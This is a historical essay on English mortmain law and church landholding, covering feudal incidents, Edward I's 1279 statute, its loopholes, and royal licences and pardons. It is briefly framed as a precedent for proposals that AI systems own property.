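# English mortmain law and church landholding as a precedent for property held by AI systems

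## Why an owner that never died troubled English law

Mortmain, from the Old French for "dead hand", is the holding of land by a corporation that never dies. The word also refers to the laws with which English kings and parliaments restricted such holding from the thirteenth century until 1960. A corporation here is any body that lawyers treat as one owner and that continues while its members change, such as an abbey, a town or a company. The underlying question of what happens to property when some owners never die has come up again because some writers on AI now propose that AI systems should own property in their own name. An AI system does not age and its operators can copy it, so its property might never pass to anyone else through a death.

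An owner that never died troubled medieval English lords mostly because it cost them income. Under feudal tenure, which worked quite differently from modern ownership, a landholder's death brought money to the lord above him, sometimes a great deal of it. An abbey never died, and because abbeys also sold very little land, the lord's loss tended to be permanent.

### What a lord gained from his tenants' lives and deaths

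In the system that grew up after the Norman Conquest of 1066, nobody except the king held land outright. The king granted estates to his great men, who granted parts of them to followers, who could grant again. Each person in the chain was the tenant of the one above and the lord of the one below, except the king, who was only ever a lord. A baron might well dislike his tenants giving land away but want to give some away himself, and this divided interest slowed the growth of a clear rule on such gifts.

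Tenants owed service for their land. Most of the king's immediate tenants held by knight's service. They owed one armed horseman, in theory for forty days a year, for each "knight's fee", a unit of obligation rather than acreage. Others held in socage, often for a rent, or by serjeanty, which meant a particular task. Walter Devenish, for example, held land in return for providing three arrows when the king hunted on Dartmoor. Military service decayed early as kings took money in place of knights, and by the accession of Edward I in 1272 it supplied few soldiers and little cash. But the feudal incidents, a group of rights that fell due at events in a tenant's life, kept their value.

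Relief was the sum an adult heir paid to take up his inheritance. William II charged whatever he could get, so heirs in effect bought back their own land. The 1225 reissue of Magna Carta, printed in Liberty Fund's *1215* (2008), fixed relief at £100 for a whole barony and at most £5 for a knight's fee.

Wardship arose when a tenant by knight's service left an heir under twenty-one. The lord took over the land and kept its rents and profits until the heir came of age. The lord had to maintain the child. Under the charter he also had to keep the houses, parks and mills in repair and hand the estate back properly stocked, but he did not have to account for the profits. The heir then entered his land without paying relief.

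Wardship came with the right of marriage, which was the right to choose the ward's husband or wife and, in practice, to sell that choice. The charter required only that the match not be beneath the heir's rank. Lords traded these rights like other assets and left them to their executors. In 1193 the Bishop of Ely paid the king 220 marks, about £147, for the wardship and marriage of Stephen Beauchamp. Archbishop Hubert gave 4,000 marks, about £2,667, for those of Robert Stuteville.

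Through escheat, a lord permanently recovered the land itself if his tenant died without heirs or was convicted of felony. In a case of felony, the king first kept the land for a year and a day.

These rights had value only if the tenant could die, leave a young child or no child, and commit a crime. Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019), an encyclopaedia article, gives the Norman phrase for such a tenant as *homme vivant, mourant et confiscant* (a man who lives, dies and forfeits).

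### The abbey as a tenant

When an abbot died, his successor did not inherit the abbey's land, because it had never belonged to the dead abbot. So nobody owed the lord relief, the payment due when an heir inherited. An abbey also could not be underage, marry, run out of heirs or be hanged for felony. Catholic Answers cites a Latin description of such a community as an everlasting body, as if its members could never die.

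English lawyers came to treat the church as a lasting owner without much theory. In Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, the clerks often entered a saint as the landholder, and in one place they charged St Paul with invading an estate that was not his. Later clerks named the church instead of the saint, and canonists, specialists in Church law, later described the church as a fictitious person. The king's judges in the thirteenth century had no general law of corporations and tended to treat the abbot as if he were the owner, which left some odd gaps. Until a statute of 1267, if someone carried off an abbey's goods and the abbot died before suing, his successor could not bring the claim. Each new abbot could, however, sue for land the abbey had lost under his predecessors.

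Many gifts to religious houses were in frankalmoin, or free alms, a tenure in which the house owed prayers and no secular service. The donor gave the land first to God and the saint and then to the monks, and he often laid the charter or a knife on the altar. But plenty of church land was held on other terms. The bishoprics and the older abbeys held by knight's service, with quotas set by the Conqueror. Peterborough owed sixty knights, St Edmund's forty, and St Albans, though not a poor house, six. Other houses paid substantial rents. A donor in frankalmoin gave up the service due to himself, but the incidents disappeared under every tenure, even where the abbey sent its knights or paid its rent in full.

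The donor's own lord also lost by the gift, though unlike the donor he had not chosen to. Suppose a knight holds an estate from a baron and gives all of it to an abbey, to hold from him in frankalmoin. The knight is now the abbey's lord and still the baron's tenant, so the baron can still demand his service. But if the knight dies and leaves a young son, the baron's wardship covers only the knight's lordship over monks who owe prayers. If the knight's line fails, only that lordship escheats to the baron.

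Bracton, the judge whose name is on the leading English law book of the thirteenth century, thought that a baron had no legal ground for complaint when land held from him passed to a religious house. The baron's rights were unchanged and only their value had fallen, so he had suffered damage but no legal wrong. The argument was respectable, but it did not satisfy the barons who were losing money. In their petition at Oxford in 1258, they listed the wardships, marriages, reliefs and escheats they were losing for ever to religious houses. Edward I banned all such transfers in 1279.

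A vacancy was the one event at an abbey that resembled a minority. The charter of 1225 recognised the king's custody of vacant bishoprics and abbeys, and confirmed a similar right for the patrons of abbeys, usually the founder's family. Vacancies could be profitable, and William II had kept sees and abbeys empty to take their revenues. They did not help an ordinary lord, because custody went to the king or the patron.

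Canon law made it harder for land to return to lay owners by sale. It forbade prelates to dissipate the lands of their churches, and the king's courts gave it some support. An abbot could sue to recover land that his predecessor had transferred without the monks' consent. A bishop needed the consent of his cathedral clergy to transfer land, and a parish rector needed the consent of his patron and his bishop. The judges explained in a 1307 judgment that a church is always under age and its clergy are its guardians, so it must not lose its inheritance through their neglect. Yet the church's lord had no right of wardship, as he would have had over a lay tenant's underage heir.

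Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, state that monastic land could not legally be sold before the Reformation. This overstates the common law rule. A sale without the monks' consent was voidable, meaning that it stood unless a later abbot had it set aside in court. If the monks had consented, a later abbot could not challenge the sale on that ground. Still, the risk that any future abbot might sue gave buyers good reason to buy other land. Monastic land seldom changed owners, but it stayed in use. Monks let farms to tenants, and by the sixteenth century they had come to prefer rents to farming with hired labour.

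### One estate over a hundred years

To gauge the size of the lord's loss, suppose a family holds an estate worth £20 a year of him as one knight's fee. Over a century, the estate brings in £2,000 and its holder dies four times, once leaving a boy of eleven as heir.

| Event | Lord's receipts from the family | Lord's receipts from an abbey |
|---|---|---|
| First succession, adult heir | £5 relief | nothing |
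| Second succession, heir aged eleven | £200, ten years' income in wardship | nothing |
| Third succession, adult heir | £5 relief | nothing |
| Fourth succession, adult heir | £5 relief | nothing |
| Total over the century | £215 | nothing |

There are three reliefs rather than four because the boy had been in ward and so owes none. The total is about 11 per cent of what the land produced.

Nearly all of the lord's receipts come from one tenant dying while his heir was a child. If all four heirs had been adults, the lord would have received £20 in a hundred years, or 1 per cent. A lordship brought small regular payments and an occasional large one, and a gift of the land to an abbey ended both.

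The £200 is a gross figure. The lord had to feed and clothe the boy, keep up the buildings and, under the older law, pay the dead man's debts. If the father left a widow, the charter gave her a third of his land for her life, unless he had settled less on her when they married. If she lived through all ten years, the wardship would bring in £133 and the century's total would fall to about £148, or 7 per cent. The example also leaves out two possible gains to the lord. One is the price of the boy's marriage, which could be very large for a rich heir. The other is escheat, which would have given the lord the whole £20 a year from the time the family died out, a chance he lost if an abbey held the land.

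The lord might notice no difference on the day of the gift, particularly if someone went on doing the service. He noticed the loss only later, when a human tenant would have died and he would have collected what was due to him. The donor and the abbey had exchanged land for prayers, and the lord, who was not part of the bargain, bore some of the cost.

### Two meanings of "dead hand"

Arguments about mortmain often switch between two meanings of the "dead hand". In the first, the hand belongs to the recipient, a corporation that keeps the land it acquires because it never dies. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, guessed that the phrase began with monks, whom lawyers counted as dead once they had taken their vows. In the second, the hand belongs to a dead donor whose instructions still govern what living people may do with the property.

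Land can be tied to a donor's purpose without having an owner that never dies, and the reverse is also possible. Catholic Answers' *Domesday Book* (2025) quotes the entry for a priest named Alwin at Turvey in Bedfordshire. Before the Conquest he held a small piece of land that he could dispose of as he pleased. William later granted him the same land as alms, and in return Alwin had to say masses every week for the souls of the king and queen. Alwin was mortal, but his land now carried a donor's purpose. If an abbey bought a farm at the market price and paid full rent for it, the farm would have an owner that never dies but would not be bound by any dead person's wishes.

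Gifts to monasteries usually combined an owner that never died with instructions that outlived the donor, because a donor who wanted prayers for ever needed a body that would last for ever to say them. These two features drew different complaints and need different remedies. When an owner never dies, other people lose the income and turnover that deaths bring, and a ruler can respond by limiting what corporations acquire or by charging them for it. A dead donor's instructions may outlive their usefulness even when the people carrying them out are mortal. Catholic Answers reports a later legal writer's view that land devoted to charity is "practically inalienable", since judges will stop any disposal of it that defeats the donor's purpose. Limits on who may own land do not solve this problem, so somebody has to be able to change the terms of the gift or set a date at which they lapse.

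### How much land the Church held

Nobody knows with any precision how much land was in undying hands. Three figures circulate, and they measure different things.

The oldest evidence is Domesday Book. From it, Catholic Answers puts the Church's possessions at 25 per cent of the country's assessment in 1066 and 26.5 per cent of its cultivated area in 1086. An assessment measures liability to tax, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Both cover the whole Church, including bishops and cathedrals as well as abbeys, and the survey did not reach the northernmost counties. According to the article, "holding" land probably meant, in many cases, a superiority with a right to certain services rather than full ownership. Church holdings were also spread very unevenly. Four minsters were lords of seven-twelfths of Worcestershire, and the Church's share was much greater in the south of England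 than elsewhere. Ayton and Davis (1987), in *Ecclesiastical Wealth in England in 1086*, call Domesday Book "difficult to interpret" on this subject, though they find a good deal in it.

It is also too early to be much use for studying monasteries. Heldring and colleagues count only 35 in England on the eve of the Conquest. Patrons founded about 600 more over the next century, and by 1535 England and Wales had 825.

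The best-known figure for the Church's holdings, a third of all land, is also the least well supported. Heldring and colleagues, following the historian R. H. Tawney, first give it as the share held by the monasteries alone, but later in the same paper they give it as the combined share of monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches. They also reproduce an estimate that the Church and the Crown together held 25 to 35 per cent of the land in 1436 and 5 to 10 per cent in 1688. If the 1436 estimate is roughly right, a third looks like the most the whole Church could have held, and only if the Crown held almost nothing. The monasteries alone must have held less.

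The last figure is for income. Alexander Savine, a historian writing in 1909, used the Valor Ecclesiasticus, the Crown's 1535 survey of church income, to estimate the gross income of all English monasteries at £161,853. Peyton (2025), in *God and Mammon*, puts this at roughly 11 per cent of English agricultural output. The match with the 11 per cent in the example above is a coincidence. Savine's total excludes bishops, cathedrals and parish clergy, but includes some income that did not come from the monasteries' own estates. Of the total, £121,659 was temporal income, largely from land and rents, and £40,194 was spiritual income, mostly tithes, the tenth of farm produce that people owed to the Church whoever owned their fields. Temporal income alone comes to about 8 per cent of output. The output figure is also for 1500, a generation before the survey.

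Monasteries that received 8 per cent of output would have owned more than 8 per cent of the land, because a landlord receives rent, which is only part of what a farm produces. If rents were a third of output, for illustration, the monasteries would have owned about a quarter of the land. If rents were half of output, they would have owned about a sixth. Savine's total therefore neither refutes nor confirms the larger estimates.

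The evidence supports the modest conclusion that religious bodies held a large minority of English land for centuries, enough to give any lord cause for worry. The estimates of the Church's share are a quarter in 1086, a third in the later Middle Ages and a tenth by 1535, but they don't form a trend because they measure different things. The first is based on tax assessments, the second is a loosely defined round number, and the third is based on monastic cash income. They therefore don't show whether the Church's share was still rising when Edward I stepped in, or whether it stopped rising afterwards.

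## The statute of 1279: a ban enforced by forfeiture

By 1279 English lords had spent about a century trying to control their tenants' gifts of land to religious houses. They had written restrictions into charters, obtained a narrow clause in Magna Carta and, in 1259, briefly won a general rule requiring religious houses to get the lord's consent. Edward I's statute went further. It banned the transfers outright and let whichever lord enforced the ban take the land.

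### Earlier attempts at control

In the early twelfth century a lord could refuse to let a tenant give land away, and could take the holding back if the tenant did so anyway. Henry II's legal reforms weakened this power, because a tenant whose lord evicted him could now sue in the king's courts. By the end of the century, as Raban recounts in *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (1982), tenants were giving land away as though they owned it outright, and laymen had begun to complain about how much of it went to the church.

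Lords first tried to regain control by contract. When they granted land, they listed in the charter the people to whom the new tenant could not pass it on. *Non-Alienation Clauses in Thirteenth-Century English Charters* (1985) collects many examples. One charter among the Percy family's records let the tenant assign his land to anyone except the chief lords, religious houses and Jews. Jewish lenders took land as security for loans and had the king's protection, which made them hard for a lord to deal with. The clergy of St Paul's Cathedral explained their reasons more fully when they granted out a London property in about 1213 to 1216. They had leased it for life without restriction between 1181 and 1202, but now they barred the new tenant from passing it to a Jew, a college, or anyone too powerful for them to distrain (seize goods from until the rent was paid).

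Religious houses were also landlords, and they used the same clauses against one another. St Peter's Abbey in Gloucester made tenants swear not to sell, exchange or pledge their land, or transfer it to another religious house, without the abbey's consent. Some lords got promises from people who already held land. Thomas the Larderer agreed with William Percy that if he even asked for permission to sell, everyone should think him false and foolish, and that he would owe 40 shillings if he broke the agreement.

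These clauses gave lords patchy protection. They bound only tenants who had accepted them, and most land in England was held under older grants. Almost every lord used his own wording, and it isn't known how well the clauses stood up when tenants challenged them in the royal courts.

The first general rule came in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta, and the 1225 reissue repeated it. Nobody could give land to a religious house and then take it back to hold as the house's tenant. If anyone did, the gift was void and the lord got the land. Some houses, including those of the Knights Templar, had royal charters that freed all their land from feudal burdens, including land they acquired later. Without the rule, a tenant could give such a house his farm, receive it back the same day, go on farming it as before and tell his old lord that the exemption now covered it.

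An outright gift, in which the monks kept the land, fell outside the words of the clause. The 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* lists several other gaps. The clause applied to religious houses, so it did not cover bishops. A house could buy land from its own tenants, because any forfeited land would have gone to the house itself as their lord. It could also take a thousand-year lease, which was not a gift but would last far beyond the lord's lifetime.

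The barons tried for something broader in June 1258, when a committee of twenty-four met at Oxford to reform the kingdom. In article 10 of the petition put before the committee (printed in English in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Property*), they asked that monks should not enter the fees of earls, barons and other lords, meaning land held from those lords, without the lords' consent. One record of the meeting contains only a bare reminder that religious persons should "purchase not so much". Brand (2003), in *Kings, Barons and Justices*, doubts that the committee had yet agreed to legislate.

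The royal council that took over the work enacted the petitioners' request unchanged, although its drafters usually widened such requests. A religious house now needed the consent of the donor's lord to acquire land. The rule was clause 14 of a set of reforms called the Provisions of Westminster, which Henry III and many of his barons heard read out in Westminster Hall on 24 October 1259. Bracton had said that a lord who lost by such a gift suffered no legal wrong, but acquiring the land without his consent was now a wrong in itself.

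The clause lasted only a few years. Henry recovered his power and left it out when he reissued the Provisions in the 1260s. The Statute of Marlborough, which made most of the Provisions permanent in 1267, also omitted it, perhaps because the clergy had influence with the king. Lords were reluctant to give it up. Brand traces how some litigants cited the repealed clause in the 1260s and some judges enforced it after 1267.

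### What Edward banned

The new statute took the form of a writ, a written order to the king's judges to have it read in court and to enforce it. Raban (1982, *Introduction*) dates it to 14 November 1279, though some printed translations give the 15th or the 25th.

In the translation in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, Edward began by recalling an earlier rule that religious men should not enter a lord's fee without his permission. He said they had done so anyway, on their own fees and other people's, by buying land and "sometimes" by accepting gifts. As a result, the kingdom was losing services meant for its defence, and lords were losing their escheats. An editor's note in *Edward I*, a collection of the king's statutes, traces the earlier rule to Magna Carta as extended in 1259. But only the 1259 clause had mentioned the lord's consent, so Edward was in effect relying on a provision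 his father had repealed.

The ban applied to everyone, "religious or other". Nobody could buy or sell land, receive it under colour of a gift, a lease or any other title, or obtain it by any "craft" or "wile", if the effect was to bring it into mortmain. Most of this wording was aimed at known evasions. The mention of leases covered the thousand-year term. Including people who were not religious caught the lay seller as well as the monastic buyer, and stopped a bishop from arguing that he was exempt because he did not belong to a religious house. The phrase about craft and wile covered anything the drafters had failed to foresee.

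Edward had therefore defined the offence by its result. This was the main advance on Magna Carta, which had banned only one kind of transaction. Whatever the donor's motives, an abbey could not take land even if it paid the full market price and promised to perform every service due from it. On paper, the lord's consent made no difference either, so the ban was stricter than the rule of 1259. It applied only to new acquisitions, and the church kept the land it already had.

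The statute did not define mortmain. Everyone understood that the ban covered abbeys, but Parliament had to declare in 1391 that it also covered towns and other lay corporations.

### Who got the land

Anyone who broke the ban forfeited the land, and the statute set out who could take it and in what order. Suppose a knight holds a farm from a baron, who holds it from an earl, who holds it from the king. On 1 March 1280 the knight gives the farm to an abbey.

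| Who could take the farm | When | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| The baron, as immediate lord | Until 1 March 1281 | He kept it for himself and his heirs |
| The earl, as the baron's lord | The next six months, until 1 September 1281 | He kept it for himself and his heirs |
| The king | Once the lords had failed to act | He granted it to a new tenant, who owed him services for the defence of the kingdom |

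If there had been more lords between the earl and the king, each would have had a further six months. When the king took the land, the lords below him kept their wardships, escheats and customary services, which Edward reserved to them. A neglectful baron therefore missed the chance to have the farm himself, but otherwise ended up roughly where he had been before the gift, with a mortal tenant on the farm again.

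The last step is loosely drafted. The king was to act "straightway after the year is completed" from the transfer, but the earl's six months would still be running then. The sensible reading is that the king waited for the earl's time to end. The king was also to act only if the lords who had done nothing were of full age, in the country and out of prison, which seems intended to protect a lord who could not have acted. The statute set no time limit on the king's own right.

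Forfeiture let Edward enforce the ban without inspectors in every county. The lord who collected from the tenant was best placed to notice a transfer, and he now had a strong reason to look for one. In the earlier example of an estate worth £20 a year, the lord received £215 from the family over a century, or a little over £2 a year on average. A gift to an abbey cost him that income, but seizing the land brought him the full £20 a year, more than nine times as much. He had a year to act before the right to seize it passed to the lord above him. The abbey stood to lose the land and, if it had bought it, presumably the purchase money too.

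The statute's weakness was that it did not require any lord to act. Many lords approved of gifts to the church because their families had founded abbeys, they wanted the monks' prayers, or they might be planning a gift of their own. Such a lord would let the year pass without claiming the land. A less pious lord could hint to the abbey that he might claim it, then accept a payment not to. The statute did not forbid this bargain, but paying one lord did not prevent the lord above him from claiming the land.

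The higher lords were supposed to act when the immediate lord ignored a transfer, but they were further from the land and could act only if they heard about it. The time limits ran from the date of the transfer, not from its discovery, so an abbey that kept a transfer quiet for a year was safe from the immediate lord, and after another six months it was safe from the next one.

When an abbey bought out one of its own tenants, it was itself the immediate lord and was very unlikely to enforce the ban against itself. The first year, when only the immediate lord could act, therefore passed unused, and enforcement fell to the abbey's own lord. The oldest and richest abbeys held much of their land directly from the king, so when they bought out tenants on those estates, only the king was left to seize the land. Raban asks whether the government of the day had the administrative resources to apply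 the law strictly, and it would have needed them most in these cases.

Even if a donor had the agreement of every lord between him and the king, the king could still claim the land, and his claim did not lapse. The donor could be sure of his gift only if he first obtained a royal licence, in which the king promised not to enforce the ban.

### The loopholes closed in 1285 and 1290

The statute's general words about craft and wile did not stop people from looking for other ways around it, and one of the best was a lawsuit. A tenant who wanted to transfer his land to an abbey would agree that the abbey should sue him for it, claiming that it had always been the rightful owner. The tenant offered no defence, and the court awarded the land to the abbey. On the face of it, the court had restored the land to its owner, and nobody had bought, sold or given anything. Few lords would have dared to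 seize land that the king's judges had just awarded to someone else.

Edward dealt with this in the second Statute of Westminster, in 1285. When a religious house sued for land and the tenant did not defend the case, a jury now had to decide whether the house really had the older right. If it did, it recovered the land. If not, the land was forfeit to the immediate lord, then to the next lord and finally to the king. The statute kept the enforcement system of 1279 and added the independent check on the facts that collusive cases had lacked. According to the *Britannica*, English landowners and their lawyers later adopted the sham lawsuit as a standard way of transferring land, called the common recovery.

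The next chapter of the same statute dealt with tenants who put up crosses on their houses to escape what they owed their lords. The Templars and the Hospitallers, two military religious orders, had privileges that protected their tenants from many demands, and those tenants marked their houses with a cross. Tenants of ordinary lords had started doing the same, hoping to pass for tenants of the orders. Edward made their land forfeit in the same way. These tenants had not transferred their land, so this was not mortmain in the strict sense, but their lords suffered the same loss, and it came from the same kind of privilege that had led to the Magna Carta clause almost seventy years before.

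A much broader statute, *Quia Emptores* ("because buyers", its opening words), followed in 1290. It addressed the lords' complaint that they were losing escheats, marriages and wardships when tenants sold land to ordinary people. Until then a seller could make the buyer his own tenant, and the lord above lost as much as he would have from a gift to an abbey on the same terms. From 1290 every free man could freely sell all or part of his land, but the buyer had to take the seller's place and hold from the seller's lord by the same services. A buyer of only part of the land owed a proportionate share of the services.

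A general freedom to sell could easily have been read as repealing the ban of 1279, so the drafters added a proviso that the new freedom did not authorise any transfer into mortmain. Parliament repealed those words in 1960, and the official text now has a row of dots under the heading "Mortmain prohibited".

In the charters of the early thirteenth century, lords had tried to restrict land sales, whoever the buyer was. Under the two statutes together, they accepted a free market among owners who would eventually die and leave heirs, but after 1290 they still kept the ban on buyers that would not die.

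*Quia Emptores* also slowly weakened enforcement of the 1279 ban. A seller could no longer create a new lordship between himself and the buyer, so the number of intermediate lords could only fall as families died out. By the late seventeenth century, according to the *Britannica*, their rights had shrunk to very little. Edward had relied on these lords to enforce the ban, and as they disappeared, enforcement depended increasingly on the Crown's willingness to act.

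### Why 1279?

Historians have not settled why Edward acted when he did, and Raban thinks the only certainty is that his motives were many and complicated.

Edward justified the statute as a defence of the realm. His father had said something similar about land held directly from the Crown, complaining in a writ that he was losing wardships and escheats, and that his barons' holdings had shrunk so far that they could not perform their services. Edward also took care that forfeited land that reached him was granted out again in return for such services. But the loss of incidents such as wardship and escheat explains the statute better than defence does, since military tenure by then supplied few soldiers and the ban applied even where an abbey would have gone on sending its knights.

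That points to pressure from the lords, who had been making this complaint since at least 1258 and had the first claim to forfeited land. Raban describes the statute as the climax of decades of anxiety among landlords. She also warns against treating them as a single party, since the Crown, the magnates and the lesser landlords had problems that differed in kind and size. The statute's terms support her warning. In 1258 the barons had asked for a veto over their tenants' gifts, which would have let each baron approve the gifts he liked. Edward gave them a ban that also covered their own gifts, and he gave himself a last claim to forfeited land that never expired, which makes it hard to believe that he acted only for the barons' benefit.

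Neither explanation accounts for the date, but Edward's dispute with Archbishop Pecham may. John Pecham, a Franciscan friar, became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1279. That summer he held a council at Reading and published a list of offences punishable by excommunication, some of which involved using royal power to obstruct the church courts. In the parliament that followed, Edward forced him to withdraw part of the list. The statute appeared the same autumn and can reasonably be read as a further warning to the clergy.

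The quarrel with Pecham may well have determined when the statute was issued, but it explains little of the content. The central complaint was more than twenty years old, and the detailed sequence of forfeitures seems designed to address lordship, not Pecham. The idea was also current abroad, where the French king had issued an ordinance on church acquisitions in 1275. Edward claimed that his prelates had advised him on the measure, although they may not have done so freely.

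Raban's book questions whether the Church was still acquiring land on a threatening scale by the later thirteenth century, and the surviving estimates of its total holdings are too rough to settle the question. The lords had reason to complain either way, because their losses accumulated even if each year brought fewer new ones. In the preamble, Edward mentioned purchases first and said that religious houses received gifts only "sometimes", which sounds more like established landlords buying neighbouring fields and their own tenants' farms than a wave of pious donations.

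The historian T. F. T. Plucknett held that property kept flowing to the church much as before, while "from every gift the king took such toll as he could get". The statute gives little support to the idea that Edward had wanted the money all along, because it put every other lord ahead of him and made no provision for a fee or a licence. But he cannot have been set on stopping the transfers altogether, because in 1280 he granted the first licence to ignore the ban.

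## Royal licences: how the ban became a paid permission

Edward I began granting exceptions to his ban within seven months. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, dates the first to 26 May 1280. About two weeks later, according to British History Online's *Calendar of Patent Rolls, Edward I* (1901), the king allowed Thomas le Barbur, a London citizen, to sell a house for the benefit of the city's Franciscan friars. Edward evidently did not object to every transfer to the clergy, since he allowed this one even though he had quarrelled with Archbishop Pecham, a Franciscan, the previous autumn.

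A licence to alienate in mortmain was the king's permission to transfer named land to a corporation despite the ban. Edward granted few before about 1300. According to Raban's research, religious houses could get a licence without much difficulty by 1305. Nichols (2009) summarises this research and tests it against local records in *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester*.

### From petition to Patent Roll

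An applicant first petitioned the Chancery, the king's writing office. The clerks then sent a writ to a local official, usually the sheriff or the escheator (the officer who looked after the king's rights to land that reverted to him). The writ ordered him to hold an inquisition ad quod damnum, a jury's inquiry into what loss the transfer would cause. Kings had ordered such inquiries since the early thirteenth century, and also used them before granting a market or a fair. The National Archives' *Chancery*, a catalogue entry for the surviving returns, lists what jurors had to establish about land: how the donor held it, what service he owed, what it was worth a year, and how the gift would affect his own position.

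One well-documented inquiry took place in York in 1318. Thomas de Northfolk, the grandson of a prosperous merchant, wanted to found a chantry, an endowment paying a priest to say masses for the dead. He proposed to give a chaplain at the church of St Mary Castlegate a rent of five marks (£3 6s. 8d.) a year to pray daily for Thomas, his parents and the rest of the family. Wright (2012) prints both the writ and the jury's reply in *The inquest ad quod damnun for the Northfolk Chantry*.

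In the writ, dated 24 October, Edward II asked the escheator, Robert de Sapy, whether the gift would cause loss to the king or anyone else and, if so, what loss and to whom. He also asked from whom Thomas held the rent, by what service, and how many lords stood between Thomas and the king. Much of the writ concerned whether the property Thomas kept would support the services he owed, including those on the rent he was giving away, and his share of local burdens such as taxes, watches and attendance at courts. Thomas also had to remain fit to serve on juries, so that extra duties would not fall on his neighbours.

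These questions covered much more than the wardships and escheats in the barons' complaints. If a man gave away too much land, his public duties could fall on other people, so local jurors had a reason to say so if they thought this would happen.

Sapy assembled twelve jurors on 3 November, ten days after the date of the writ. They swore that the gift would harm nobody, that Thomas held the rent directly from the king for a customary payment called gavelgeld, and that his remaining property would cover all his obligations. They did not list or value that property, and their whole reply takes up about a dozen lines. Wright calls the documents perfunctory, which seems fair.

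If there had been a lord between Thomas and the king, that lord could still have claimed the property despite a royal licence. A careful donor therefore also obtained the consent of every intermediate lord, and the jurors' answer showed the Chancery who those lords were.

The escheator and the jurors sealed their findings and sent them back with the writ. Officials often wrote the king's decision on the returned document and used that note as the authority for letters patent, an open letter under the king's seal. If the king wanted money for the licence, the applicant paid a fine into the hanaper, the Chancery's fee office. This fine was an agreed price, not a punishment. Clerks copied the letter onto the Patent Rolls, the parchment record from which historians count licences.

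A licence protected the donor against the statute but not against other claims to the property. Thomas's chantry lost the property he first gave it because of a connection with the Knights Templar, an order the pope had suppressed. Thomas replaced the lost property with another rent, and the chantry lasted about two centuries.

Thomas gave a rent, but Nichols also describes a licence for land, which in 1330 allowed St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol to acquire 200 acres from Edmund de Lyouns. Edmund held directly from the king, by the service of a sixth of a knight's fee. The official valuation was only 2 shillings a year, partly because the land was common pasture where the abbey's animals already grazed all year. The abbey paid a fine of 40 shillings, twenty times that valuation. Land usually sold for about twenty times its yearly value, so the licence cost as much as the land itself should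 have. The king's officials probably did not believe that 200 acres were worth so little.

### Licences up to a yearly limit

From early in Edward II's reign, a religious house could also obtain a general licence, which let it acquire land up to a stated yearly value without naming the land in advance. The first examples date from about 1309 to 1312.

A house with a general licence still had to apply for a further licence each time it found land it wanted, and officials deducted the value of that land from its limit. If a priory with a general licence for £10 a year bought fields worth £2 a year, it could then acquire further land worth £8 a year. It normally paid no fine unless it went over the limit.

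The limit gave the house a strong reason to want low valuations. If jurors valued land worth £4 a year at £2, the house could acquire twice as much under the same licence. The jurors were local men, perhaps sometimes the house's own tenants, and had little to gain by objecting. Jones and Raban both found that the Crown's valuations did not always match the land's true value.

Officials seem to have known this, because they sometimes deducted much more than the declared value. Nichols gives several fourteenth-century examples from the west Midlands.

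| House | Property | Declared yearly value | Deducted from the general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studley Priory | A house, 4 acres and 51 shillings of rent | 3 shillings, after services due | 60 shillings |
| Kenilworth Priory | An earlier grant | 20 shillings | 30 shillings |
| Kenilworth Priory | A house and a virgate (very roughly 30 acres) | 10 shillings | Enough to complete the licence |
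| Lanthony Priory | The manor of Elmore | £12 | The full £10, with a fine of £20 as well |

Nichols finds some of these deductions almost inexplicable. Jones, drawing on Raban, offers two possible reasons. The Crown wanted to guard against undervaluing, and its freedom of action was limited for as long as a house had part of a general licence left to use. Counting a small purchase as the last one under a licence would have ended that limit.

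Even so, some houses took decades to reach their limits. Jones studied Crowland Abbey, Thorney Abbey and Spalding Priory, three Benedictine houses in the fens of eastern England. Crowland obtained a licence to acquire land worth £20 a year in 1327 and did not reach the limit until 1398. Thorney obtained one of the same size in 1314 and reached its limit in 1392. Spalding obtained licences for £20 in 1312 and £10 in 1329, and reached both limits in 1391. Either these houses were buying very little land or they were buying some of it without telling the king.

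### Pardons for unlicensed purchases

The monks of Thorney bought land without telling the king. They copied their land transactions into a register called the Red Book, which Jones compared with the Patent Rolls. He found scores of acquisitions that evaded the law, especially under Abbot William II (1305–1322). The monks sometimes used nominees, who took the land in their own names. These acquisitions made up a sizeable part, though not most, of the land Thorney gained between 1279 and 1348.

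Buying land illegally was a tolerable risk because kings often forgave it. According to British History Online, Edward I ratified Norwich cathedral priory's purchase of 11 acres of land and half an acre of pasture in 1281, although the monks had broken the mortmain statute less than two years after he issued it.

Cirencester Abbey in Gloucestershire acquired land without a licence on a much larger scale. In 1313 Edward II charged it £200 for land it had acquired from 58 people. Further fines brought the total to £234 for more than 130 acquisitions, an average of about 36 shillings each. Nichols found no sign that the abbey ever forfeited any of this land. Its lands and rents probably brought in around £400 a year, so it could afford the £200, though not comfortably. Other pardons were very cheap. In 1355 Kenilworth paid 6s. 8d. for a pardon covering land that earlier priors had taken over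 without permission.

The Crown had made another concession in 1312 by letting religious houses set illegal acquisitions against their general licences. A house that had bought land secretly could declare it and have the value deducted from its limit. This made unlicensed buying much less risky, because a house saved the cost and trouble of a licence if nobody noticed the purchase, and could keep the land by using up part of its allowance if somebody did. Jones suggests that one of Thorney's licences may have been insurance against discovery.

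A religious house could still lose land. By 1428 the Crown had seized the manor of Wolston, which Kenilworth had bought without a licence, and was taking £12 a year from it. In Gloucestershire, escheators took 66 acres and four houses from Lanthony, but the king ordered their return in 1412 after an inspection showed that the seizure was unjustified. Kings also disciplined officials who failed to act. In the early 1340s Edward III summoned an escheator, Simon Basset, to explain why he had not acted against Cirencester. By then royal officials had taken over much of the work of finding illegal transfers.

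### How far the ban slowed the Church

Raban's counts of licences are the broadest evidence of the ban's effect. Licences were scarce for the first twenty years, became common after 1300 and peaked in about 1335. She infers from the early scarcity that the statute held back the Church's acquisitions at first.

Raban also explains in *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) why nobody should rely on the exact totals. Historians must decide arbitrarily what to count, especially for the early years, before the Chancery had settled on a standard form. Raban included royal gifts of land not worded as licences, and the few grants to towns. She left out exchanges, cash grants and confirmations of land already in mortmain, and she recorded pardons separately. Another scholar could reasonably count differently and get different totals, though Raban thought the broad trends would remain.

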